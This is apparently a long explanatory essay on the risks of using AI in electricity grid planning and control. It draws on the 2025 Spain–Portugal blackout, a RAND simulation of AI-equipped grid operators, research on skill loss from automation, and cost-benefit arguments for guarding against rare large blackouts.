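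The best design has many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. Most fires are therefore small, but a spark in an unlikely place can burn a huge patch. The design performs badly if the forester was wrong about where sparks land. If they land evenly across a forest designed for a different pattern, large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire through.

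The same reasoning applies to a utility that uses circuit breakers to divide its customers into sections. Suppose a fault cuts off everyone in its section. In a given area, let

- p be the number of faults per customer each year
- s be the number of customers in a section
- a be the yearly cost of a breaker, in units where cutting off one customer costs 1.

A section has ps faults a year, and each cuts off s customers. Dividing the loss by the number of customers gives ps for each of them, and each customer's share of the breaker's cost is a/s. The utility wants to minimise the sum:

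ps + a/s

The sum is smallest when p = a/s², so the best section size is

s = √(a/p)

An area with a hundredth of the faults should therefore have sections ten times as large.

| Faults per customer, compared with the worst area | Best section size |
|---|---|
| The same | 100 customers |
| One hundredth | 1,000 customers |
| One ten-thousandth | 10,000 customers |

To see how often large failures happen, rank all customers from the most to the least exposed, and suppose the fault rate falls exponentially along the ranking. The share of all faults that occur beyond any point in the ranking is then proportional to p at that point. Since p is proportional to 1/s², the chance that a fault cuts off more than s customers is

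(100 ÷ s)²

This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2. The power law appears because the utility saves money on breakers where faults are rare, not because the hazards themselves follow one.

The calculation is a simple version of one by Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*. For a two-dimensional forest they derived an exponent of 1.5. Most estimates for real blackouts are between 0.8 and 1.2, which means a heavier tail than this kind of optimisation alone would produce. The breaker example also has no cascades. Ódor, Papp and colleagues (2023), in *Improving power-grid systems via topological changes*, write that highly optimised tolerance is probably better suited to certain failures without cascades. Carlson and Doyle say their forest is not a realistic model of any particular system.

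Even so, their reasoning points to a risk in using AI to plan a grid. A model that estimates fault rates more accurately lets a utility put its breakers, repair crews and spare equipment where they help most. Average losses fall, but areas that look safe get less protection. If the training records are too short to include an ice storm, the model may treat a vulnerable area as safe.

If a storm made faults as common per customer in the safest area of the table as in the worst one, each fault in the supposedly safe area would cut off 100 times as many people as a fault in the other.

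### The price of a more cautious design

A planner can reduce the largest losses by giving them extra weight. Newman and colleagues tested this on the forest by changing what the forester was trying to maximise. If a fire burns a fraction s of the forest, the value of the outcome is

(1 − s)^α ÷ α

When α is 1, the forester cares only about the average harvest. Lower values make large losses count for more. When α is −3, losing 90% of the forest is about 140 times as bad as losing 50%, compared with 1.8 times as bad when α is 1.

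| Forester's attitude | Average yield |
|---|---|
| Cares only about the average (α = 1) | 0.904 |
| Cautious (α = −3) | 0.900 |
| Very cautious (α = −5) | 0.888 |

The cautious designs made the largest fires much rarer and eliminated the risk of losing the whole forest. They reduced the harvest by only 0.4% and 1.8%. Newman and colleagues also expected such designs to cope better with mistakes about where sparks would land, because the largest patches were smaller, but they did not test this.

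The breaker example gives a similar result. The cheapest design would have allowed sections of up to 10,000 customers. If the utility instead limits every section to 2,000, the largest failure is 80% smaller, and the combined cost of interruptions and breakers rises by only about 1.2%. The limit adds little cost because it affects only areas where the utility had bought few breakers. It also helps when the utility has misjudged an area, because each fault in an unexpected storm would cut off at most 2,000 customers.

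Caution will not always reduce average performance so little, and Newman and colleagues note that the loss could be larger in other models. Firebreaks and circuit breakers are cheap compared with power stations, and in the earlier example of ten self-sufficient regions, the additional reserves cost $450 million a year. Still, the results show that a design with the best average performance can carry a large risk that could be removed with little loss of performance. A utility that uses AI to plan its network could look for such cases by asking for the cheapest plan under several limits on the worst loss.

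### Whether operators have cut their reserves

No operator seems to have reported cutting its reserves because of AI. That is weak evidence that none has, because operators set reserves for many reasons and rarely publish how much each reason counted. RAND's simulation of a cold week ended with larger reserves, but a week is too short for companies to respond by closing power stations.

A reduction in reserves is not necessarily dangerous. In the earlier example, AI halved an operator's usual forecast errors, and the operator halved its reserve from 1,000 MW to 500 MW. Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve, with a typical size of 250 MW under the old method and 125 MW with AI. On one day in 1,000, conditions are so unusual that AI is no better than the old method, and the typical error is 500 MW with either. On average, demand would exceed the forecast by more than the reserve this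 often:

| Forecast and reserve | On ordinary days | On unusual days | On any day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, 1,000 MW | Every 86 years | Every 120 years | Every 50 years |
| AI, 1,000 MW | Almost never | Every 120 years | Every 120 years |
| AI, 750 MW | Almost never | Every 41 years | Every 41 years |
| AI, 500 MW | Every 86 years | Every 17 years | Every 14 years |

With the full reserve, AI makes shortages less than half as frequent. If the operator halves the reserve, shortages become more than three times as frequent, even though the forecasts on ordinary days are twice as good. A 750 MW reserve gives the operator half the possible saving and leaves the risk only slightly higher than it was at first. The operator could do better by keeping 500 MW on most days and more when the weather is unlike anything in the training data, provided it can recognise such days in advance.

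Reliability standards set a minimum safety margin, but operators can choose to keep more. In the earlier example of three 100 MW lines, the N-1 rule is met whether the city uses 180 MW or 200 MW. After one line fails, each remaining line has 10 MW to spare if the city uses 180 MW and none if it uses 200 MW. An operator with better forecasts could move from 180 MW to 200 MW without breaking the rule.

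Weather-based power line ratings are the clearest case of better information turning margin into usable capacity. Fixed ratings leave capacity unused on cool days. Nobody planned this spare capacity as a reserve, but it can still help when two failures happen at once. If operators use it for routine power flows, they will need other protection on those days.

To find out whether AI is reducing margins, regulators could ask operators to report their reserves, line loading and largest forecast errors before and after they adopt it. A change would show up in these reports within a few years, but might take decades to show up in the record of large blackouts.

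## Whether faster automatic control stops cascades or spreads them

When a grid runs with less margin, people have less time to respond to a failure, so operators may want automatic equipment that responds faster. Such equipment can stop a cascade or spread it before anyone can intervene. It did both on 28 April 2025, when Spain and Portugal lost power.

The blackout cut power to more than 50 million people and was Europe's worst in over 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) does not list AI among the causes. The blackout is still relevant to AI because an AI controller would share the grid with the same relays and have to act within the same few seconds.

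### Why voltage can rise out of control

This blackout spread because the voltage was too high, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe. Most large blackouts spread when overloaded lines disconnect.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment raises the voltage nearby when it supplies reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. A long power line supplies a nearly constant amount and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current, so a line carrying little current raises the voltage.

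Conventional power stations can adjust their reactive power continuously. Grid operators can also connect shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb a fixed amount. The electronics of wind and solar farms could help too, but Spanish rules made most of these farms absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage:

reactive power absorbed = output × tan(arccos(power factor))

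At a power factor of 0.98, a wind or solar farm absorbs about 0.2 Mvar of reactive power for every megawatt it produces. If farms reduce their output by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 Mvar less, and the voltage rises even if it is already too high. Portugal required its wind and solar farms to help control voltage automatically. According to *Iberian blackout*, by the power engineer Janusz Bialek (2026), Portugal had no voltage problem of its own and lost power only because Spain did.

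### From oscillation to blackout

The trouble began at 12:03, half an hour before the blackout, when faulty controls at a solar plant made voltage and power swing about 0.63 times a second. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol. Maio's *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* reports that they cut exports to France by 800 MW. They also reconnected lines to tie the Spanish grid together more closely.

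A slower oscillation followed at 12:19, with the Iberian grid swinging against eastern Europe about once every five seconds. The operators cut exports by another 500 MW and disconnected some shunt reactors, because the voltage was dipping too low.

These measures stopped the two oscillations but left the lines lightly loaded and some reactors disconnected, which both raise voltage. Most of the times below come from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, and the time when the blackout was complete comes from Digital Substation.

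| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First oscillation |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second oscillation |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise quickly, and large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW over the next 48 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
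| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic systems start cutting off customers |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |
| 00:22 the next day | Portugal's grid is fully back in service |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully back in service |

The complete blackout came 89 seconds after voltage began to rise quickly. Power took up to 16 hours to return to some parts of Spain. Spain and Portugal lost about 31,500 MW of demand, roughly half as much as North America lost in the 2003 blackout.

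The grid had met the N-1 rule that morning, and losing 355 MW of generation should not have been a problem for a country using more than 25,000 MW. However, the plants behind the Granada transformer had also been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. When they disconnected, the voltage rose further and other plants disconnected, so even less reactive power was absorbed.

WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* quotes the panel as saying that it could not explain some of the early disconnections because the plants' owners had no records of the faults.

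### Where automation was missing

At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. The rest could have lowered the voltage, but staff had to decide which reactors to connect and then switch them by hand. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), updated after the final report came out, states that the panel concluded manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. The panel recommends automatic control of the reactors.

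Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, had argued in its own report that reactors are unsuitable for compensating for power stations that fail to control voltage continuously. The company was responsible for the reactors, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument is partly right. The panel found that several conventional power stations provided the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) adds that operators could not see this shortfall in real time. Still, the panel's simulations showed that larger reactive power reserves could have prevented the cascade, and automatic reactors would have been one way to provide them.

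Spain also had very little equipment designed for this job. Maio notes that only one STATCOM, an electronic device that adjusts reactive power almost instantly, was in service. It could absorb up to 150 Mvar, less than the absorption the grid lost near Granada alone.

Automation protected the rest of Europe when the Spanish and Portuguese grids fell out of step with it. Relays cut the lines to France within about two seconds, faster than control room operators could have made that decision, and only a small area of France briefly lost power.

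Spain has since begun to automate voltage control. By the end of October 2026, Red Eléctrica had authorised 15,000 MW of renewable plants to provide it (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables*). That was 46% of the capacity that could do so.

### Where automation spread the failure

Most of the plants that disconnected did so automatically to protect their equipment from high voltage, but many acted too early. At least ten disconnections violated the applicable requirements. Some relays acted instantly when they should have waited for a brief rise to pass, and others measured the voltage inside the plant's own network, which can differ from the voltage on the main grid. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the main grid there was at 417.9 kilovolts (kV), below the usual European limit of 420 kV.

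Better relay settings would not have solved the whole problem. Spanish rules allowed the main grid to reach 435 kV at times, but plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants could therefore legally disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach.

An invented example shows why the timing of relays matters. Suppose the voltage is 432 kV, and five plants have relays that disconnect them at 434, 436, 438, 440 and 442 kV. A disturbance raises the voltage by 2 kV, which triggers the first relay, and each plant that disconnects raises it by another 2 kV. If each relay acts within a tenth of a second, all five plants disconnect within half a second, before an automatic reactor that takes one second to lower the voltage by 2 kV can prevent it. If the relays have a two-second delay, the reactor brings the voltage back to 432 kV in time and no plant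 disconnects.

Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers when the frequency falls, also failed to help. Engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation, not for excess voltage. It worked as intended, but cutting off customers reduced the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power. Bialek concludes that this raised the voltage and led more plants to disconnect.

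A setting chosen by the operators caused a similar mismatch. During the first oscillation, they had switched the direct-current link with France to carry a constant amount of power. It kept carrying that amount as the Spanish grid collapsed, and it was the last link to disconnect.

The panel did not find that the oscillations from the solar plant's faulty controls directly caused the blackout, but measures to counter them helped to raise the voltage. The faulty controller therefore had effects far beyond its own plant, partly through the reasonable decisions of people responding to it.

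### When fast control can win

Albustami and Taha simulated 185 disturbances on four standard test grids to find out when fast control can stop this kind of cascade. Other plants disconnected in 55 of the simulations. They predicted that 60 of the disturbances would push at least one plant's voltage to its relay's limit, and calculated whether fast changes in reactive power could prevent any disconnection during the first second in those cases.

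Fast changes were enough in 34 cases, and a more detailed simulation confirmed that no plant disconnected during the one second planned for. In six of the 34, plants disconnected later. Planning for two seconds prevented this but required 1.3 to 2 times as much reactive power.

In most of the other 26 cases, the voltage jumped past a relay's limit before any device could respond. In one, this took less than 5 milliseconds, while the fastest device needed 20 to start, so a more sophisticated controller would not have helped.

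What did help was changing how the plants behaved. The table gives the number of plants that disconnected in the worst predicted cascade on three of the grids. (The fourth had no cascades.)

| Plants' behaviour | Standard 39-node grid | Northeastern North America | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportion of reactive power, as in Spain | 11 | 4 | 17 |
| Reactive power adjusts to local voltage | 2 | 0 | 1 |

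When the relays waited 0.2 seconds before acting, the cascade on the British grid shrank from 17 plants to 6, but the delay made little difference on the other two grids. Manually switched reactors contributed nothing within the first second.

Each plant needs only a simple formula to adjust reactive power to local voltage, so these results support fast automation but not AI in particular. They also come from simplified grids, and nobody has yet compared them with field measurements.

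Software could also help before a cascade starts. Albustami and Taha simulated a larger grid under conditions similar to Spain's and screened 74 possible disturbances. Their method flagged 46 as dangerous, including all 33 that were dangerous in the detailed simulation. The screening took 220 seconds. Spanish operators had about ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and the fast rise in voltage, so such a warning could have reached them in time.

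However, the method requires the voltage that each relay measures. When the researchers used only measurements from the main grid, they had too little data to judge 98% of the plants. AI might do the calculation faster, but it would need the same data, and Spain's operators had little of it.

### RAND's simulated grid

The Spanish relays followed fixed rules, but an AI controller may choose among many actions, and its choices affect what others do next. Tapia and colleagues explored this in a January 2025 RAND simulation that treats a grid as a game between two kinds of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce and want to keep costs down. Load aggregators, which manage demand for many customers, decide how much to consume and gain from consuming more. Both incur a penalty when supply and demand do not match.

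At each step, the program picks one operator at random. Unless a communication fault has cut that operator off, it may change its output or consumption. It usually chooses an action with a high payoff, but not always:

chance of choosing an action ∝ e^(T × payoff)

The higher T is, the more reliably operators choose the best action. At any finite T, they occasionally choose a bad one.

In the main experiment, operators with AI could choose from all possible actions, while the others could choose only those close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve operators of each kind. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at each level and measured the combined payoff of all the operators.

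With one AI-equipped operator of each kind, the grid improved slowly. With three, it improved faster and stayed fairly stable. With more than three, it improved even faster at first, but more of the runs then fell into a much worse state, and none of those runs returned to the best state.

The researchers attribute this to the size of the mistakes. An operator without AI could make only a small change, which the next operators could easily correct, but an operator with AI could make a huge one. The next operator might then be the wrong kind to correct it, have too narrow a range, or make another mistake.

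A rough calculation shows why the number of AI-equipped operators matters. Suppose each of their decisions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a large mistake. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one large mistake is about 10% if they make a tenth of all decisions and 55% if they make four fifths. In the second case, there are also fewer cautious operators left to correct it.

When Tapia and colleagues limited AI-equipped operators to nearby actions, the grid no longer fell into the worst state. This supports limiting a controller's range as a safeguard, but the grid did better when only a few operators had AI and their range was unrestricted. With the limits, the combined payoff settled about 60 times as far below the best possible value as in that case. In the worst state, it was nearly 300 times as far below. The payoff has no units that would translate into money or blackouts, so these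 ratios show only how the outcomes rank. The researchers suggest that a somewhat wider range might do better.

Other variants gave AI-equipped operators more frequent turns, more reliable communications or a stronger tendency to choose the best action. None of these made the grid fall into the worst state. But in the variant with more frequent turns, all operators could choose only nearby actions, so the result doesn't show that speed is harmless. Nobody tested fast operators that could also choose more distant actions, the combination that most worries people who fear larger accidents.

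### How much the simulation can show

The largest problem is that Tapia and colleagues at RAND could not fully reproduce the model they had adapted, which Wang and colleagues published in 2020. Both teams found the low, stable state, but only the RAND team also found the much better one near zero. Tapia and colleagues say the possible reasons include different starting conditions or settings and the lack of the original code. If the better state results from their programming, the fall from it may be weak evidence about real grids.

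The comparison also depends on what counts as AI. In the original model, every operator could choose from all actions. RAND's team restricted the actions available to operators without AI, so the experiment could equally be about the benefits of caution. In practice, a reckless human trader might have a wider range of actions than an AI controller.

The simulation also does not model lines overloading or plants disconnecting, so it cannot show a cascade. Tapia and colleagues present the results as suggestive and specific to one algorithm, and their working paper had not gone through formal review. They sensibly recommend human oversight for AI in critical roles, but they did not test it in the simulation.

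The finding about large, sudden changes is more convincing because something similar happened in Spain. Wind and solar plants changed their output quickly, and no rule limited how fast plants with a fixed proportion of reactive power could do so. The panel recommends smoothing such changes, which would limit their speed without reducing their size and give other equipment time to compensate.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

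People cannot take over during a cascade that lasts seconds. They may be able to act before or after it, as the Spanish operators did, but only if they still know how.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge points out that automation leaves people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. They then need manual skill to steady the process and an understanding of it to diagnose the fault. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators brought a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting the target. Such skills deteriorate without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner.

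More reliable automation fails less often, but it can leave operators less prepared for each failure because they practice less. If a control room has five crews and its AI fails once a month, each crew has to take over about once every five months. If the AI becomes ten times as reliable, each crew takes over only about once every four years.

### Evidence from pilots, control rooms and medicine

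The best-known example is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Over the Atlantic, the automatic flight system handed control to the crew after an airspeed sensor gave faulty readings. The crew let the aircraft stall, and everyone on board died. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* quotes the official investigation, which named the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause. This finding does not prove that the pilots had lost a skill they once had.

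Pilots seem to lose some skills more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. If the same is true of grid operators, they may remember how to switch a line but struggle to work out which one to switch. However, the sample was small and the pilots used conventional automation.

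Aviation regulators have responded by telling airlines to preserve manual skills. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration has issued several alerts on the subject, and recommends that surgeons also practise without AI and take regular skills tests.

Some of the most direct evidence on AI and skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. They may have come to rely on the AI to point out growths. But the study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain part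 of the decline.

Most control-room research has not measured whether faster automatic control stops or spreads cascades. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), for example, reports an experiment comparing operators who had AI advice, prioritised alarms and digital procedures with operators who had only the alarms and procedures. The group with AI reacted faster in two scenarios and was more accurate in one of them. The benefit seemed limited in the most difficult situations, when operators need help most. The researchers warned against relying too much on the tool, but the experiment did not test how operators perform when they lose AI after using it for months.

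No published study seems to have measured skill loss from AI among grid operators, partly because few of them have used it for long. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI advice in transmission control rooms as still in its infancy. GridOptions, one of the first tools, offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and lets them choose. Choosing among plans probably preserves more skill than watching a machine carry one out, but operators may still get worse at devising plans themselves.

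Utilities could start measuring crews' emergency skills now, before AI advice becomes routine. Before adopting an AI tool and each year afterwards, they could give crews the same simulated emergency without AI and record how long they take to find the fault and how many wrong actions they take. Comparing the results with those of crews that never used the tool would show whether any decline came from AI or from something else, such as experienced staff retiring.

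### Restarting a grid by hand

Grid operators almost never have to use their skills in restoring power after a blackout, whether or not they use AI. In 2025, Spanish operators tried to restart several regions using each region's own power stations. This failed in Galicia, Andalusia and elsewhere, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Some of the power stations meant to start without outside electricity had trouble doing so, and telephone links to power stations and local networks failed.

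Even so, Spain restored its transmission grid in less than 16 hours. Its regulator warned in October 2026 that the restoration process had never been tested in full (González 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). The ENTSO-E panel recommends realistic tests of power stations' ability to restart, and joint exercises for everyone involved, at least every three years. If operators start using AI to plan restoration, they should hold some of these exercises without it, since a blackout could also disable the computers and data links the AI uses.

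## How to weigh steady savings against rare large accidents

Restart exercises, automatic reactors and second suppliers cost money every year, while the accident they guard against may never happen. AI can instead save a little money every day and perhaps one day contribute to an enormous loss. Economists calculate the expected yearly damage by multiplying each possible loss by its yearly probability and adding up the results. A planner can then compare that total with the yearly saving.

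### The break-even saving

In the earlier example, each of ten regions had a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. Suppose an outage in one region causes 1 unit of damage, and damage grows with the square of the number of regions out at once, because neighbours that have also lost power cannot help. An outage in two regions then causes 4 units of damage, and an outage in all ten causes 100.

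With ten separate controllers, the expected damage is

0.0914 × 1 + 0.0042 × 4 + 0.0001 × 9 + … = 0.109 units a year

where the first number in each product is the chance that exactly one, two or three regions fail. With one shared controller, it is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0 unit a year. The shared controller therefore has to save at least 0.89 units a year more than the separate ones to break even. If it saves nothing, it has to be about nine times as reliable, failing once in about 920 years.

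The result depends heavily on how fast damage grows:

| Damage grows with | Expected damage, separate controllers | Expected damage, shared controller | Yearly saving needed to break even | Reliability needed if it saves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of regions out | 0.100 | 0.100 | None | The same |
| That number to the power 1.5 | 0.104 | 0.316 | 0.21 | 3 times |
| Its square | 0.109 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 9 times |
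| Its cube | 0.128 | 10 | 9.87 | 78 times |

If damage is merely proportional to the number of regions, the shared controller is better as soon as it saves anything at all.

As a middle course, the regions could run separate copies of the same software. If one failure in ten comes from a flaw that disables every copy, and damage grows with the square of the number of regions that fail together, the expected damage is about 0.2 units a year. This avoids nine tenths of the extra damage from full sharing, and the regions can still buy from one supplier.

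### What lost electricity is worth

Economists price these units using the value of lost load, the cost to customers of going without one megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity. The consultancy Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), a survey of Texas customers, estimates it at $35,685 per MWh for a one-hour outage, $10,435 for eight hours and $13,581 for sixteen. The one-hour outage costs the most per MWh because even a short interruption stops work.

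The averages combine very different values. For a one-hour outage, households valued each lost MWh at $3,964 and small businesses at $666,907. The small-business figure is so high partly because these firms use little electricity, so even a moderate financial loss is large per MWh. Only 3% to 7% of households sent the survey completed it, and those who did may care more about outages than most.

Another method estimates the cost of an outage from economic statistics. Golding, Kumar and Mertens, in *Cost of Texas’ 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, estimated that Texas firms produce $6,733 of output with each MWh. Their figure for households was $117.60, about the retail price of electricity. That price understates what an outage costs households, since most people would pay far more than usual to keep the heating on in a freeze.

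Official values of lost load also vary. In 2025 regulators let MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, raise its value from $3,500 to $10,000 per MWh (Cook, 2025, *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K*). A planner using the new figure would value the same precaution nearly three times as highly, although the risk had not changed.

The consultancy NERA recently estimated the value of avoiding power cuts in Great Britain at £23,271 per MWh, but warned that such figures can mislead. British customers care more about avoiding power cuts in winter, but the value per MWh is lower in winter because they use more electricity. Software that used values per MWh to minimise losses could therefore wrongly treat a winter outage as less serious than one at another time of year.

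Suppose that each of the ten regions uses 1,000 MW and that an outage lasts eight hours. At the Texas value of $10,435 per MWh, one unit of damage is about $83 million, and the shared controller must save $74 million a year to break even. If electricity costs $50 per MWh to produce, the ten regions spend $4.4 billion a year on it, so the controller would have to cut that cost by 1.7%. Some of the AI uses described earlier might save that much. If damage grew with the cube of the number of regions, the required cut would be 19%, which is much less plausible.

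### Whether damage outgrows the size of a blackout

There is better evidence that damage grows quickly with the length of an outage than with its breadth. Economic Insight's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long-duration supply interruptions* (2025), written for a British network company, notes that the standard British value comes from scenarios of outages lasting up to four hours. That value therefore misses harms that appear later, such as spoiled food and illness from cold.

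In one worked example, a household with vulnerable residents and an electric car loses power for five days. The standard value puts the harm at £835, and the fuller method puts it at £2,304. Only about £140 of the £2,304, for being unable to use the car, depends on the outage covering a wide area. Closed supermarkets and pharmacies add roughly £5 per household. By this method, the outage's wide area accounts for about 6% of the harm.

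This does not rule out squared growth, because the method covers only households and takes the length of the outage as given. A wide blackout may last longer because repair crews are busy everywhere and regions that cannot restart by themselves have to wait for their neighbours, as Galicia and Andalusia did in 2025.

Past blackouts don't reliably show how fast damage grows, because their costs are uncertain. For the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the highest estimate is about eleven times the lowest. The lowest comes from CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail*, which puts Spain's loss at less than €400 million. CaixaBank Research found that consumer spending fell by 34% that day, but people made up over half of the lost purchases within two days.

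They assumed that investment, exports and government spending were unaffected, so their estimate misses much of the damage to industry. For example, crude oil can solidify in a refinery's pipes during a long stoppage, according to El Español's *Repsol, Moeve e industrias retienen sus reclamaciones por el apagón* (2025). Spain's employers' association put the direct cost to businesses at about €1.6 billion, according to RTVE's *Repsol demanda a las eléctricas por el apagón de abril de 2025* (2026). EPRINC (2026), an energy research group, cites an investment bank's estimate of €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion.

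GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. Insurance Journal reports higher figures from a scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's.

| Blackout | People without power | Estimated cost | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Over 50 million | €0.4–4.5 billion | €8–90 |
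| North America, 2003 | 50 million | $4–10 billion | $80–200 |
| GovAI's estimate | 100 million | $100 billion | $1,000 |
| Lloyd's scenario | 93 million | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | $2,600 to over $10,000 |
| Texas, 2021 | 11 million | $80–130 billion | $7,300–11,800 |

GovAI's estimate is about $140 per person per day. Dhillon's *Black Thursday* reports that in the 2003 blackout many people had no power for at least 14 hours and some for 35. If the average outage lasted about a day, that blackout cost $80–200 per person per day, so GovAI's figure is roughly what we would expect if cost grew in proportion to the number of people affected and the length of the outage. The Lloyd's figures imply much faster growth, unless the scenario assumes a far longer outage.

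Losses in Texas reached about $100 billion, though only 11 million people lost power, for around three days. This seems to contradict GovAI, but the total includes storm damage, some of which would have happened even with the power on. Golding and colleagues valued the lost electricity alone at $4.3 billion. The true cost of the outage is probably between these two figures, and it should include deaths. *Winter Storm Uri 2021* (Donald, 2021) links at least 210 deaths to the storm. Valuing each life at $10 million, close to the figures American agencies use, would add $2.1 billion.

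An AI failure that cuts people off for three days during a freeze could do more harm than one that cuts off several times as many people for an afternoon in spring. A planner who counts only how many regions share a controller would miss this.

### Too few failures to estimate the risk

Even a $100 billion accident can be worth risking if it is rare enough. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Analysis shows power outages cost US electricity customers billions* estimates that major outages cost American customers an average of $67 billion a year between 2018 and 2024. The study counts any outage that affected at least 30,000 customers, or 15% of a county's customers if that is fewer, so most were far smaller than a regional blackout. If AI reduced the cost by 1%, it would save $670 million a year, enough to offset one $100 billion accident about every 150 years.

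It is very hard to learn from experience whether a new system will cause such an accident more or less often than that. If a system has run for n years without failing, its yearly chance of failure could still be as high as about

3 ÷ n

After 30 years without a failure, a controller's yearly chance of failing could still be almost 10%. At any higher rate, such a good record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Showing that the shared controller is nine times as reliable as the separate ones would take about 2,750 years without a failure. Sharing also slows learning, because ten separate controllers provide ten years of experience each year and a shared one provides only one.

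A longer record of failures does not always make the risk clearer. North America had 435 recorded blackouts in 15 years, an average of 29 a year. When Weron and Simonsen added four more years of data, the average rose to 34 a year, but they could not tell whether market reforms, new reporting procedures or chance explained the increase.

Engineers can instead estimate the probability of each step that leads to an accident and multiply the results. For example, an accident might require the controller to give a dangerous command, the relay to miss it, and the operators to react too late. But if each estimate could be off by a factor of three, the product could be off by a factor of 27. Multiplying also underestimates the risk when the steps share a cause.

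Sometimes the decision is clear despite these uncertainties. Golding and colleagues calculated that if a freeze costs $4.3 billion once a decade, Texas can justify spending up to $430 million a year on prevention. They estimated that protecting new gas wells against cold would cost $85–200 million a year, and equipping all 162 gas-fired power plants would cost up to $95 million in total. If these measures prevented most of the losses, they would be worthwhile even at the lowest estimate of the damage, so the legislature could decide without knowing whether the true figure was thirty times higher. The choice between shared and separate controllers is harder because plausible assumptions lead to opposite conclusions.

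### Expected value or extra caution

A certain loss of $1 million a year and a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of losing $100 billion have the same expected loss, but many people would pay extra to avoid the second. Whether a government should do the same depends on how large the loss is compared with what people have, and whether they can recover.

One argument for caution is that each further dollar lost hurts more. Economists often assume that well-being grows with the logarithm of income. Each dollar of a loss that takes away a fraction s of someone's income then counts as

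−ln(1 − s) ÷ s

dollars of a very small loss. The result is 1.005 for a loss of 1%, 1.39 for 50% and 2.6 for 90%. A $100 billion loss is about 0.3% of a year's output in the United States, so if all Americans shared it equally, this argument would hardly change the answer. In a real blackout, most people lose little while some lose a business or a relative, and the argument is much stronger for them. Compensation would help with the first kind of loss but not the second.

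Another argument concerns irreversible losses. Newman and colleagues give the example of a gambler who maximises the average return and is certain to end up ruined. Suppose someone repeatedly stakes all their money on a bet with a 60% chance of doubling it. After ten rounds, their average wealth is six times their starting sum, but they have a 99.4% chance of having nothing. The average comes entirely from the rare case in which they win every time. A country that takes a small risk of permanent collapse every year is in a similar position, because later savings cannot make up for the collapse.

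The case for using expected value is that governments make many such decisions, and a country can recover from most blackout losses. Over time, a government that picks the option with the best average outcome will usually end up with more money and fewer deaths than one that pays extra to avoid every large accident. Caution can also harm people, as the estimated harm from banning driverless cars showed. A rule that any conceivable catastrophe outweighs any saving would forbid both AI and connections between regional grids, since those connections can also spread failures.

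After the blackout, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, began to run more conventional power stations to keep the voltage steady. By the end of April 2026 this had cost €711 million, about 2% of the electricity system's total costs, according to *Red Eléctrica unveils a new suite of measures* (2026), published by the operator's parent company, Redeia. If the blackout cost €415 million, as Spain's economy ministry estimates, these measures would have to prevent one like it every seven months to pay for themselves. At the investment bank's upper figure of €4.5 billion, preventing one every six years would be enough.

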